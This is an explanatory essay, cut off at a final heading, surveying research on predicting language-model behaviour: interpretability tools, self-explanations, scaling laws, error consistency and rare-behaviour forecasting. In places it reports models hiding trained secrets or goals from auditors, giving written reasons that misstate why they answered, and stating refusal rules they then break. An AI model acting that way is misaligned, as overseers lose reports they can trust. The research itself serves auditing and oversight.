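In one prompt, a user asks for an explanation of a 50-line animation script that contains the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, said the function returns 2 to 9. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

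In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) traced the mistake to the function's parameter names by editing the prompt. When they renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names suggest the two ends of a range, but the function uses the parameters as a multiplier and an offset. Further edits gave the following results.

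| Change to the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed (a, b) | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment added that explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The names "min" and "max" interact. Compared with neutral names, "min" alone adds about 14 points and "max" alone about 4, but together they add 84. So renaming either one is enough to explain why Gemma gave the wrong range rather than the right one. A comment stating the correct meaning barely helps, which would have been hard to guess from the conversation.

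The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, automated such investigations in a system called CHIVE. It takes prompts mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and draws 30 responses to each. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of the responses. The same model then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, draws 30 new responses, and has another model count how many show the behaviour. A final check discards investigations whose experiments support their conclusion poorly. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in model fees.

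The researchers drew up to four claims from each investigation, each that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and dropped claims in between. Leaving this gap is sensible because rates based on 30 responses are imprecise. If the true rate is 50% before and after an edit, the two measured rates will typically differ by about 13 points by chance. The false claims are also hard to spot because they come from edits that the investigating model had considered worth trying.

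### Reading the activations did not help

The predictor in the main test was Claude Opus 4.8, a later model. It read a conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The activation oracle answers questions about activations, the natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words, and the sparse autoencoder lists labelled features. Karvonen and his colleagues then repeated the test with predictors from two other companies.

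Each score below is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim about Gemma as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
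| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the conversation alone, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for claims about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more consultations did not help, and neither did letting another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. The researchers had all helped to develop at least one of the tools, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

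They looked for the reason in the outputs of the natural-language autoencoder. These usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but explicitly said that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints accompanied 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they were somewhat informative. But the predictor could apparently get nearly all of that information from the conversation, because combining the hints with its estimates raised the score by only 0.001. The previous section raised the same problem with the Dallas prompt.

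The descriptions did change the predictor's answers, usually towards a prediction that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false ones rose from 74% to 81%.

The same reasoning can succeed or fail. In one successful case, a user asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. A predictor then estimated the chance that Gemma would recommend a different kind of model if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. Gemma kept making the same kind of recommendation, so the predictor was right.

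In the other case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The user had not mentioned that name, which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The predictor at first leaned towards thinking that the default mattered. It then read the descriptions, which were about famous streamers. Because xQc is one, it concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default did not matter. This was wrong, as replacing the default eliminated the behaviour.

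### What the negative result covers

The predictors could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because a predictor that can edit the prompt can run the experiment itself, and one that can edit the activations can nearly do so. This is reasonable, but other researchers had used interventions to confirm that the Texas features affected the answer "Austin". The study therefore provides little evidence about what the tools can do when combined with experiments. It also did not test attribution graphs, which might supply the missing causal evidence.

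We also don't know how high a score is possible. Some of these effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. If so, even predictions based on a perfect description of the activations would contain errors.

Another concern is how the cases were selected. The researchers cut the Gemma claims from 4,433 to 1,294 by keeping only those with concrete causes, repeatable effects and edits that changed only one thing, and by balancing true and false claims. The tools were no more useful on the full set, but even that set contains only behaviours that prompt edits could explain well. The tools may do better on questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but consider failure on checkable questions a bad sign for questions that can't be checked.

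Defenders of the tools might reply that they are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had done this. They described only the behaviour to two older models and asked for five possible causes. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are not many, and a cause is easier to guess when someone has already described the behaviour clearly. But the result suggests that choosing between plausible causes, which the main test measured, is harder than suggesting them.

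### Where internals have helped

The same kinds of tools have done clearly better in auditing games, where researchers fine-tune a model to have a secret or a hidden goal and an auditor tries to discover it. One model had learned to keep a word secret. A successful strategy was to read the activations at the marker that opens the model's turn and look for a concept that did not appear in the conversation.

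This strategy would not have helped with randomNum, where "max" and "min" are visible alongside 50 lines of code and it is hard to tell which details mattered. Fine-tuning on a narrow task, by contrast, tends to leave a conspicuous trace unrelated to the current prompt. Karvonen and colleagues add that results in auditing games can depend a lot on how researchers trained the secret into the model, so success there may not carry over to behaviour that nobody deliberately trained.

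A model's internals can also help predict how well it will handle new inputs. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which programs examine a language model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem and decide whether it would still be right on altered versions, for example with different numbers. In a trial with one model of eight billion parameters, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a simple classifier that used the activations at the end of the prompt was right 58% of the time. Another, which used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned, reached 69%.

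The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the first result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Štefánik and colleagues also did not report how well someone could do by reading the model's written solution, the comparison that the tools failed in the CHIVE study. They cite earlier work with a similar aim, including *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors* (Huang and others, 2025), which looked for signs of generalisation in internal circuits. *Can interpretation predict behavior on unseen data?* (2025) looks for such signs in attention patterns.

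A classifier of this kind learns from many labelled examples which activations tend to precede failure. A predictor in the CHIVE study had no such examples and had to infer an effect from a description. So the activations might contain useful information even if reading descriptions of them helps nobody.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest explanation of a language model's response to get is the one the model writes itself. That explanation is sometimes wrong, even when there is no apparent reason for the model to hide anything. Given a list of 14 television shows and asked to write a story about two of them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when Karvonen and colleagues moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

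*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its answers help a judge predict its other answers. It used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A judge saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. On average, explanations raised accuracy by 30 to 32 points when the judge was a weaker language model, and by 15 to 16 points when it was a stronger one. The gain was similar whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

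These gains are large partly because the judges started low. When the related question included an extra fact, for example, the weaker judge's accuracy without an explanation was 40.5% and the stronger judge's was 62.7%. Judges could apparently decline to guess, and this seems to have counted as an error, which would explain a score below 50% on yes-or-no questions. Explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making judges more willing to guess.

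Human participants also predicted better with explanations. They worked on 50 questions, each with seven variations, and the notes they wrote about their guesses suggest that they used the explanations. The model judges' gains depended on the variation. Replacing a key word with a related one usually gave the weaker judge its largest gain, while changing "all" to "some" gave the stronger judge one of its largest.

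*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real people to avoid invented variations. The tested models judged, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to quit, from a short description with a fixed set of entries, much like a loan form. A predictor then said how the model would judge a second record that differed in at most two entries. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs, mostly of records like these but also of some moral dilemmas. Five smaller or cheaper models served as predictors.

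Explanations from every one of the 18 models helped, raising accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the room for improvement,

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, eliminates a third of the errors, so its normalised gain is a third. The normalised gains in the study ranged from 11% to 36.5%. The predictors appear to have been right about two thirds of the time without explanations, judging by these figures and the gains in points.

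The average includes explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These made up between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2's answer was to go straight, with the explanation that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, its answer changed to swerving, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

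Results also varied a lot by subject, with a normalised gain of 6% for the moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that whether self-explanations are faithful depends heavily on the model and the task.

Models are also hard to predict because they do not always give the same answer twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on a single response ignore this inconsistency, and gives other reasons to doubt that models' explanations reflect the true causes of their answers. Mayne and colleagues measured how much the inconsistency matters for two of their models. A predictor who always knew the most likely answer would have reached normalised gains of 78% and 91%, whereas actual explanations gave about 35% for both. So randomness accounts for part of the shortfall, but most of it must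 have other causes.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

An explanation can help a predictor even if it contains no special knowledge of the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% with the models' own explanations to 31.7% with the replacements.

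They take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasons. The difference was consistent across all five families, but explanations from a different model gave about nine tenths of the benefit. If the predictors were initially right 70% of the time, a difference of three points in normalised gain is less than one point of accuracy. Most of the benefit probably comes from learning how a capable language model would typically think about such a case.

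Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B on the results of experiments on itself, and trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same results. The two were then equally good at predicting how new edits would affect Qwen, and the same was true with the roles reversed. Both had learned how the target model behaves, which an outside observer can also learn. The researchers note that a study by Li and others of the same two models found privileged access when the only possible cause was a hint in the prompt, so such access may exist but be fragile.

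### Training models to explain themselves better

Developers could try to improve a model's explanations by rewarding those that help a predictor. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applied this idea to models' written reasoning. In one setting, the researchers added a cue to the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. The reasoning passed if it revealed whether the model would have answered differently without the cue. If it failed, the model rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model on rewrites that passed.

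A second model acted as monitor and used the reasoning to detect when a cue had changed the answer. Its score was

√(share of influenced answers it detected × share of other answers it correctly cleared).

For one model and dataset, training increased the share of influenced answers that the monitor detected from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. If that rate were exactly 3%, the score would have risen from about 34% to 92%, or about 58 points. In the main result, training raised the score by 35 points.

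Training helped much less when the altered input was a related question, raising the monitor's accuracy by only about 2 points from roughly 75%. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Training on cues did not improve performance on related questions, nor did training on related questions improve performance on cues. Training also worked poorly for cues that argued against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. One model's score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while its score on cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%.

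Pres and colleagues got large gains by training models to describe their behaviour in general. In one experiment, a model learned to imitate a hundred named coins, each with a different probability of heads, and then had to state those probabilities. They scored its answers with *R*², which is 1 if the stated numbers are exactly right and 0 if they are no better than always naming the average. For coins left out of the training in self-description, *R*² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model given the true probabilities of the other coins did no better.

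The other experiment looked at the rules a model gives for which requests it refuses. An outside auditor who relied on these rules predicted the model's refusals correctly 36% of the time before training and 92% after. If the auditor could choose only between refusal and compliance, the original rules were worse than tossing a coin. This is plausible, because one model wrote that it would not produce discriminatory content and then produced it when asked.

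Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on their experiments, and got different results for two similar tasks. In the first, a model had to say whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did this about as well as Opus 4.8, on new conversations and on prompts from a different source. The training also improved answers about planted opinions, which it had not targeted. When asked whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion, the untrained Qwen3-8B always said yes. The trained version said yes in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was not.

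The second task was to explain the behaviour in the model's own words. Training helped the larger model decide when to attribute its answer to a planted cue, raising its accuracy from 59% to 68%, but did not help the smaller model. In ordinary conversations, the trained models' explanations, which were specific and confident but often wrong, made weak predictors more accurate and strong ones less accurate.

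The first task is easier in an important respect, because the question names a possible cause and the model only has to judge it. To write an explanation, the model must find the cause among everything in the prompt. People usually want an explanation to find the cause for them, since anyone who already suspects a particular cause can test it by editing the prompt.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how much the predictor could already work out without an explanation. Explanations helped Hong and Roth's weaker judge twice as much as the stronger one, and in the CHIVE study they helped only the weaker predictors. A weak predictor may not know when Aristotle lived, so an explanation that mentions the date helps it even if the date played no part in the model's answer. A strong predictor already knows the date and gains only from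 information specific to the model.

The tasks also differ. A medical record has perhaps ten entries, and an explanation that names the important ones covers most of what could change. An ordinary conversation can change in countless ways, and the most important factor may be one that nobody would think to mention, such as a show's position in a list. When researchers plant a cue, they reduce the problem to a single factor. The clearest example is Hase and Potts's method, which gained 35 points with cues and 2 without them.

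The tests also require different kinds of explanation. Pres and colleagues' auditor needed a general rule about refusals, and training could make the model's rule match its behaviour across a whole category of requests. Karvonen's predictors needed to know why one particular response occurred, which a general rule may not explain.

All these gains measure how much a particular reader learned about particular changes, not how well a model's explanations describe its computation. That may be enough for someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour, but the gains will not apply to a better-informed reader or a different set of changes.

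### Explanations from larger models

Among small models, Mayne and colleagues found that larger ones explained themselves better in these tests, contrary to the idea that explanations become less accurate as models grow. In the Qwen 3 family, explanations became steadily more useful as the number of parameters increased. The version with 0.6 billion parameters misled all five predictors with 15.1% of its explanations, compared with 7.4% for the version with 32 billion. Commercial models showed no clear trend. Three earlier studies that Mayne and colleagues cite found positive, mixed and negative effects of size.

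Hase and Potts compared Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. Before training, the monitor scored 35% at detecting the influence of cues on both models. After training, it scored 61% on the smaller model and 70% on the larger one.

These comparisons give little support to Lanovaz's claim, but they keep the task the same as the model grows. People use larger models for longer and harder tasks, where there is more to explain and predictions can go wrong in more ways.

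## Which behaviour becomes more predictable with scale and which less

Whether larger models are harder to predict depends on what one wants to predict, because a good forecast of one aspect of a model's behaviour can be useless for predicting another. Engineers planning a language model may want to know its average loss, which measures how well it predicts text. A customer might want to know what it will score on a test, a regulator how often it will give dangerous advice, and a user how it will answer a particular question.

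In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and others found it paradoxical that the loss of large models on a broad range of text is predictable while their specific capabilities and outputs are not. In their view, the predictable loss encourages companies to build such models quickly, but the unpredictable capabilities and outputs make it hard to anticipate what will happen after release. Lanovaz, writing in the same year, discussed only the unpredictability.

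### Average loss

A language model's loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave this token before seeing it. A scaling law describes how the average loss falls as models grow. One common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* / *C*^α,

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, or compute. Researchers estimate the constants *E*, *A* and α from small models. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

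Suppose three small models, trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, have losses of 3.6, 2.8 and 2.4. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.8 and the next by 0.4. If the improvement keeps halving, a model with 1,000 units will have a loss of 2.2, and no model will get below 2. In the formula, *E* is then 2, *A* is 1.6 and α is about 0.3. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the actual next token, compared with 3% for the smallest model.

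Such forecasts can be very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026), which studies models of particle physics data instead of text, fitted a scaling law to small models and used it to predict the loss of five later models. The later models used up to 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit, and the largest prediction error was 0.66%.

Models do not become harder to predict as they grow, if the measure is average loss. But average loss is of little use to a user, since two models could have the same average even if one were better at chemistry and the other at history.

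### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its score is usually the share that a model answers correctly. Scores are harder to forecast than loss because an answer can suddenly change from wrong to right. Suppose that, over four model sizes, the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, while one wrong option stays at 0.40. If the models always choose the most probable option, the first three are wrong and the fourth is right, although the probability of the right option rose by the same 0.04 each time. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and others that this step from probabilities to a chosen answer is why capabilities have been so hard to predict from scale.

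Averaging over many questions smooths out these jumps if they happen at different sizes, but often not enough. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated a lot or showed no trend.

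The trend can also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, Lourie and colleagues found that scores changed direction in one study and rose smoothly in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no apparent trend because its models were too similar in loss. The figure of 39% therefore probably depends as much on that set of experiments as on the tasks.

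Researchers at Apple came to a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute with the formula

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α,

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If α is 0.3, ten times as much compute halves −log *Q*, which is the same as taking the square root of *Q*. A score of 25% would rise to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. They fitted the formula to their smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school maths problems.

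These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models with a consistent recipe, ignored scores less than five points above chance when fitting the formula, and did not extrapolate very far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, for its models and benchmark, forecasts were useful up to about a hundred times the compute of the largest model in the fit and unreliable beyond that.

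A law based on compute can also leave out the effects of what companies do after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training a model to follow instructions, for example, can change its scores substantially without changing that run's compute.

If every small model scores zero on a task, there is no trend from which to predict the scores of larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to solve this by giving the models hints. It fits one formula to the scores of small models at several levels of hinting, then uses the formula to predict how larger models will score without hints. This works only if the effect of hints follows the same pattern all the way down to no hint.

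Forecasters can also do without a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of many public models to predict how accuracy would develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. Such a network may be one of the better ways to predict a model's scores, which would help an engineer plan, but because it is also a black box, it would not explain why the scores change.

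### One question at a time

A user who knows in advance that a model will score 80% still doesn't know which questions it will get wrong. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems, but noted that success on individual problems could fall as models grew, even when the average improved smoothly.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict which individual questions a language model would answer correctly. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each one requires. They also recorded how hard each answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a program to predict from these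 19 numbers whether the model would get a question right.

The program's score measures how well it ranked successes above failures, on the same scale as in the CHIVE study, where guessing gives 0.5. The program averaged 0.84 on the kinds of task it had learned from, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its scores were higher for larger models in the Llama 3 family.

| Parameters | Questions the model got right | Prediction on familiar tasks | Prediction on new tasks |
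|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.6% | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| 3 billion | 37.8% | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| 11 billion | 46.3% | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| 90 billion | 64.5% | 0.860 | 0.834 |
| 405 billion | 68.3% | 0.870 | 0.843 |

If growth made behaviour harder to predict, one would expect the opposite. However, Zhou and colleagues suggest that small models scored low partly because the benchmarks contain few questions easy enough for them. The trend also did not extend to the most capable model they tested, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It got 84% of the questions right but was less predictable than GPT-4o, which got 71%. Predictions for reasoning models also got much worse on new benchmarks, perhaps because these had too few questions that the models found hard.

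Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in 2026, gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. This figure may be the ranking measure that was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models in 2025, rather than the share of correct predictions. Either way, the program predicts whether an answer will be right, but not what the mistake will be if it is wrong.

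### What people expect

Most users have no such program and have to judge a model from the answers they have already seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people learning what a model had got right or wrong and then judging where else it would succeed. These judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict them.

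Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes are heavily penalised, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than weaker ones on the questions people choose to give them. Suppose people trust a weak model with only ten questions, and it gets all ten right. They are more impressed by a stronger model, so they trust it with a hundred, and it gets 95 right. If each right answer earns one point and each mistake loses twenty, the weak model scores ten and the stronger one scores minus five.

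People may misjudge what a model can do because they expect it to resemble a person. Someone who can solve university maths problems can normally do arithmetic, but Zhou and colleagues note that language models sometimes solve such problems and still fail at arithmetic. People who have used chatbots every day since 2024 may have learned to expect this, though each new model can fail on different tasks.

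### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling also makes a single response hard to predict. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its next answer correctly more than 60% of the time without knowing the random numbers used in sampling.

Setting the temperature to nearly zero removes most of this randomness, but small numerical differences can remain. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The order can depend on how many other requests the computer is processing. The difference is usually far too small to affect the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one is chosen,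 and every later token depends on that choice.

Small changes of wording can have much larger effects, as the renamed parameters did in the CHIVE study. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning lowered accuracy by up to 12%. It also cites work showing that when models are fine-tuned with different random seeds, their individual predictions can differ in 70% of cases even if their accuracy is the same.

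### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An error that a model repeats every time is easy to predict once somebody has seen it. Hägele and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They split the error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance,

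error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

where both totals cover all the questions in a test.

One way to calculate this uses the Brier score. On a question with four options, write the right answer as *y* = (1, 0, 0, 0) and each answer of the model as a similar list *f*, with a 1 for the option it chose. If *f̄* is the average of these lists, then

average of ‖*y* − *f*‖² = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + average of ‖*f̄* − *f*‖²,

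where ‖ ‖² means that one squares the four numbers and adds them up. A model that always chooses the same wrong option has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is 0.

A model that chooses at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average error is ¾ × 2 = 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which gives a squared bias of (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. The other 0.75 is variance, which is half the error, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. The last column below shows how often you would be right if you always predicted the model's most common answer.

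| Behaviour | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Best prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Random choice | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Right 10% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 90% |

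Error-incoherence is therefore a poor measure of how unpredictable a model is overall. The last two models are equally easy to predict, but one has an error-incoherence of 0.1 and the other 0.9. If a model always answers a question with either the right option or one particular wrong option, its error-incoherence on that question equals its share of right answers.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

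Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They recorded which automated tests each software repair passed.

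They collected at least 30 responses per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three responses to each, so the variance reflects both the prompt and sampling. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different measure of error, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. They asked the commercial models to state a probability for each option. The Brier score gave similar trends.

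In every task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared responses to the same question, split at the median length. The longer responses were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly less consistent. This does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a long argument may be able to plausibly reach more of the answer options than a short one. In that case, the pattern would come partly from the questions.

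Telling models to reason longer, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every commercial model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several responses also reduced error-incoherence, since the average of ten has a tenth of the variance of a single response. For the random guesser in the table, averaging ten would lower error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.09, although its average answer would be no closer to the right one. Averaging is also impractical when the model takes irreversible actions.

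The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On the easiest general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in both cases. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

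The table suggests how improvement could produce this trend. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question, a larger one is right half the time, and a still larger one is right 90% of the time. Error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, while the best prediction of the model's answer is right 100%, then 50%, then 90% of the time. Answers become harder to predict as models begin to get the question right, and easier again once they usually do. If people keep giving larger models harder questions, many of those questions could be ones the models get right only some of the time.

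Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less error, but variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The result is clear, but the experiment's setup is very different from a chatbot.

### Criticism of the measure

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects mainly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent system acts in a confused way, but the measure covers only how a system's errors divide between bias and variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and almost no bias would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample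 error-consistency" would have been a more precise name.

The critique also argues that the original presentation exaggerated the effect of model size. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. The objection seems fair. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence inconsistent, and describe the finding about long tasks as their most robust.

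Most of the dispute over this research is about whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. The narrower finding is more useful for predicting responses. A single failure after long reasoning is a weaker guide to what the model will do next time than one after short reasoning. But the experiments date from the summer of 2025, and the measure requires a known right answer, so it is hard to apply to an ordinary conversation.

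### Rare responses

Testers can often estimate how frequently a model gives a certain type of response by running it many times, but this works badly for rare responses. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a company whose model has a million conversations a day should expect it about ten times a day.

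Counting bad responses in a small test reveals little about a rare behaviour, because nearly every attempt produces none. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and others, 2025) proposes estimating the probability of a bad response to each prompt, even if no such response appears. The highest of these probabilities in a small test are then used to forecast what will happen with many more prompts.

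Suppose the highest probability of a bad response is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts, and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will produce the bad response about once in every hundred attempts. The tester would have learned this without seeing the response. Like a scaling law, the method extends a trend from small to large, but it increases the number of prompts while the model stays the same.

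The forecast also assumes that later prompts will come from the same sources as the test prompts. A larger sample of ordinary Twitter messages might have helped Microsoft estimate how often Tay would say something offensive to ordinary users, but it would not have included the coordinated abuse Tay received.

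## Whether a science can rest on the behaviour of machines

The forecasts in the previous section did not require anyone to examine a model's parameters. Lanovaz wants to build a science on this kind of outside observation. He would leave the internal state of machines to engineers, while behaviour analysts would study how a machine's surroundings affect its responses and learn to change those responses without rewriting code.

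He imagines a care home that buys a robot to keep its residents company. The robot talks to the residents but never responds to the staff, who find this disconcerting. An engineer could rewrite the program. If the robot learns from the consequences of its actions, a behaviour analyst could instead reward it for responding to younger people, and the engineer could then copy its trained state.

In behaviour analysis, a reinforcer is a consequence that makes a response more frequent. The term describes an effect on behaviour, not the process that produces it, so Lanovaz thinks it applies to machines as well as animals. Suppose a robot says "hello" to people and to rats, but only people interact with it. If it eventually greets only people, their attention reinforced the greeting, whatever algorithm the robot learned with.

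Lanovaz asked his colleagues to debate the proposal, and some behaviour analysts have since argued along similar lines. According to *reinforcement could end us* (2025), a post on Behavior Analysis Blogs, there is no sign that AI would need sentience or consciousness to become threatening. Another post on the same site concludes that people who worry about the behaviour of AI systems should study it systematically, with the approach that has worked for living organisms. These posts support the general idea but do not test it.

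### Rewarding a chatbot with a smile

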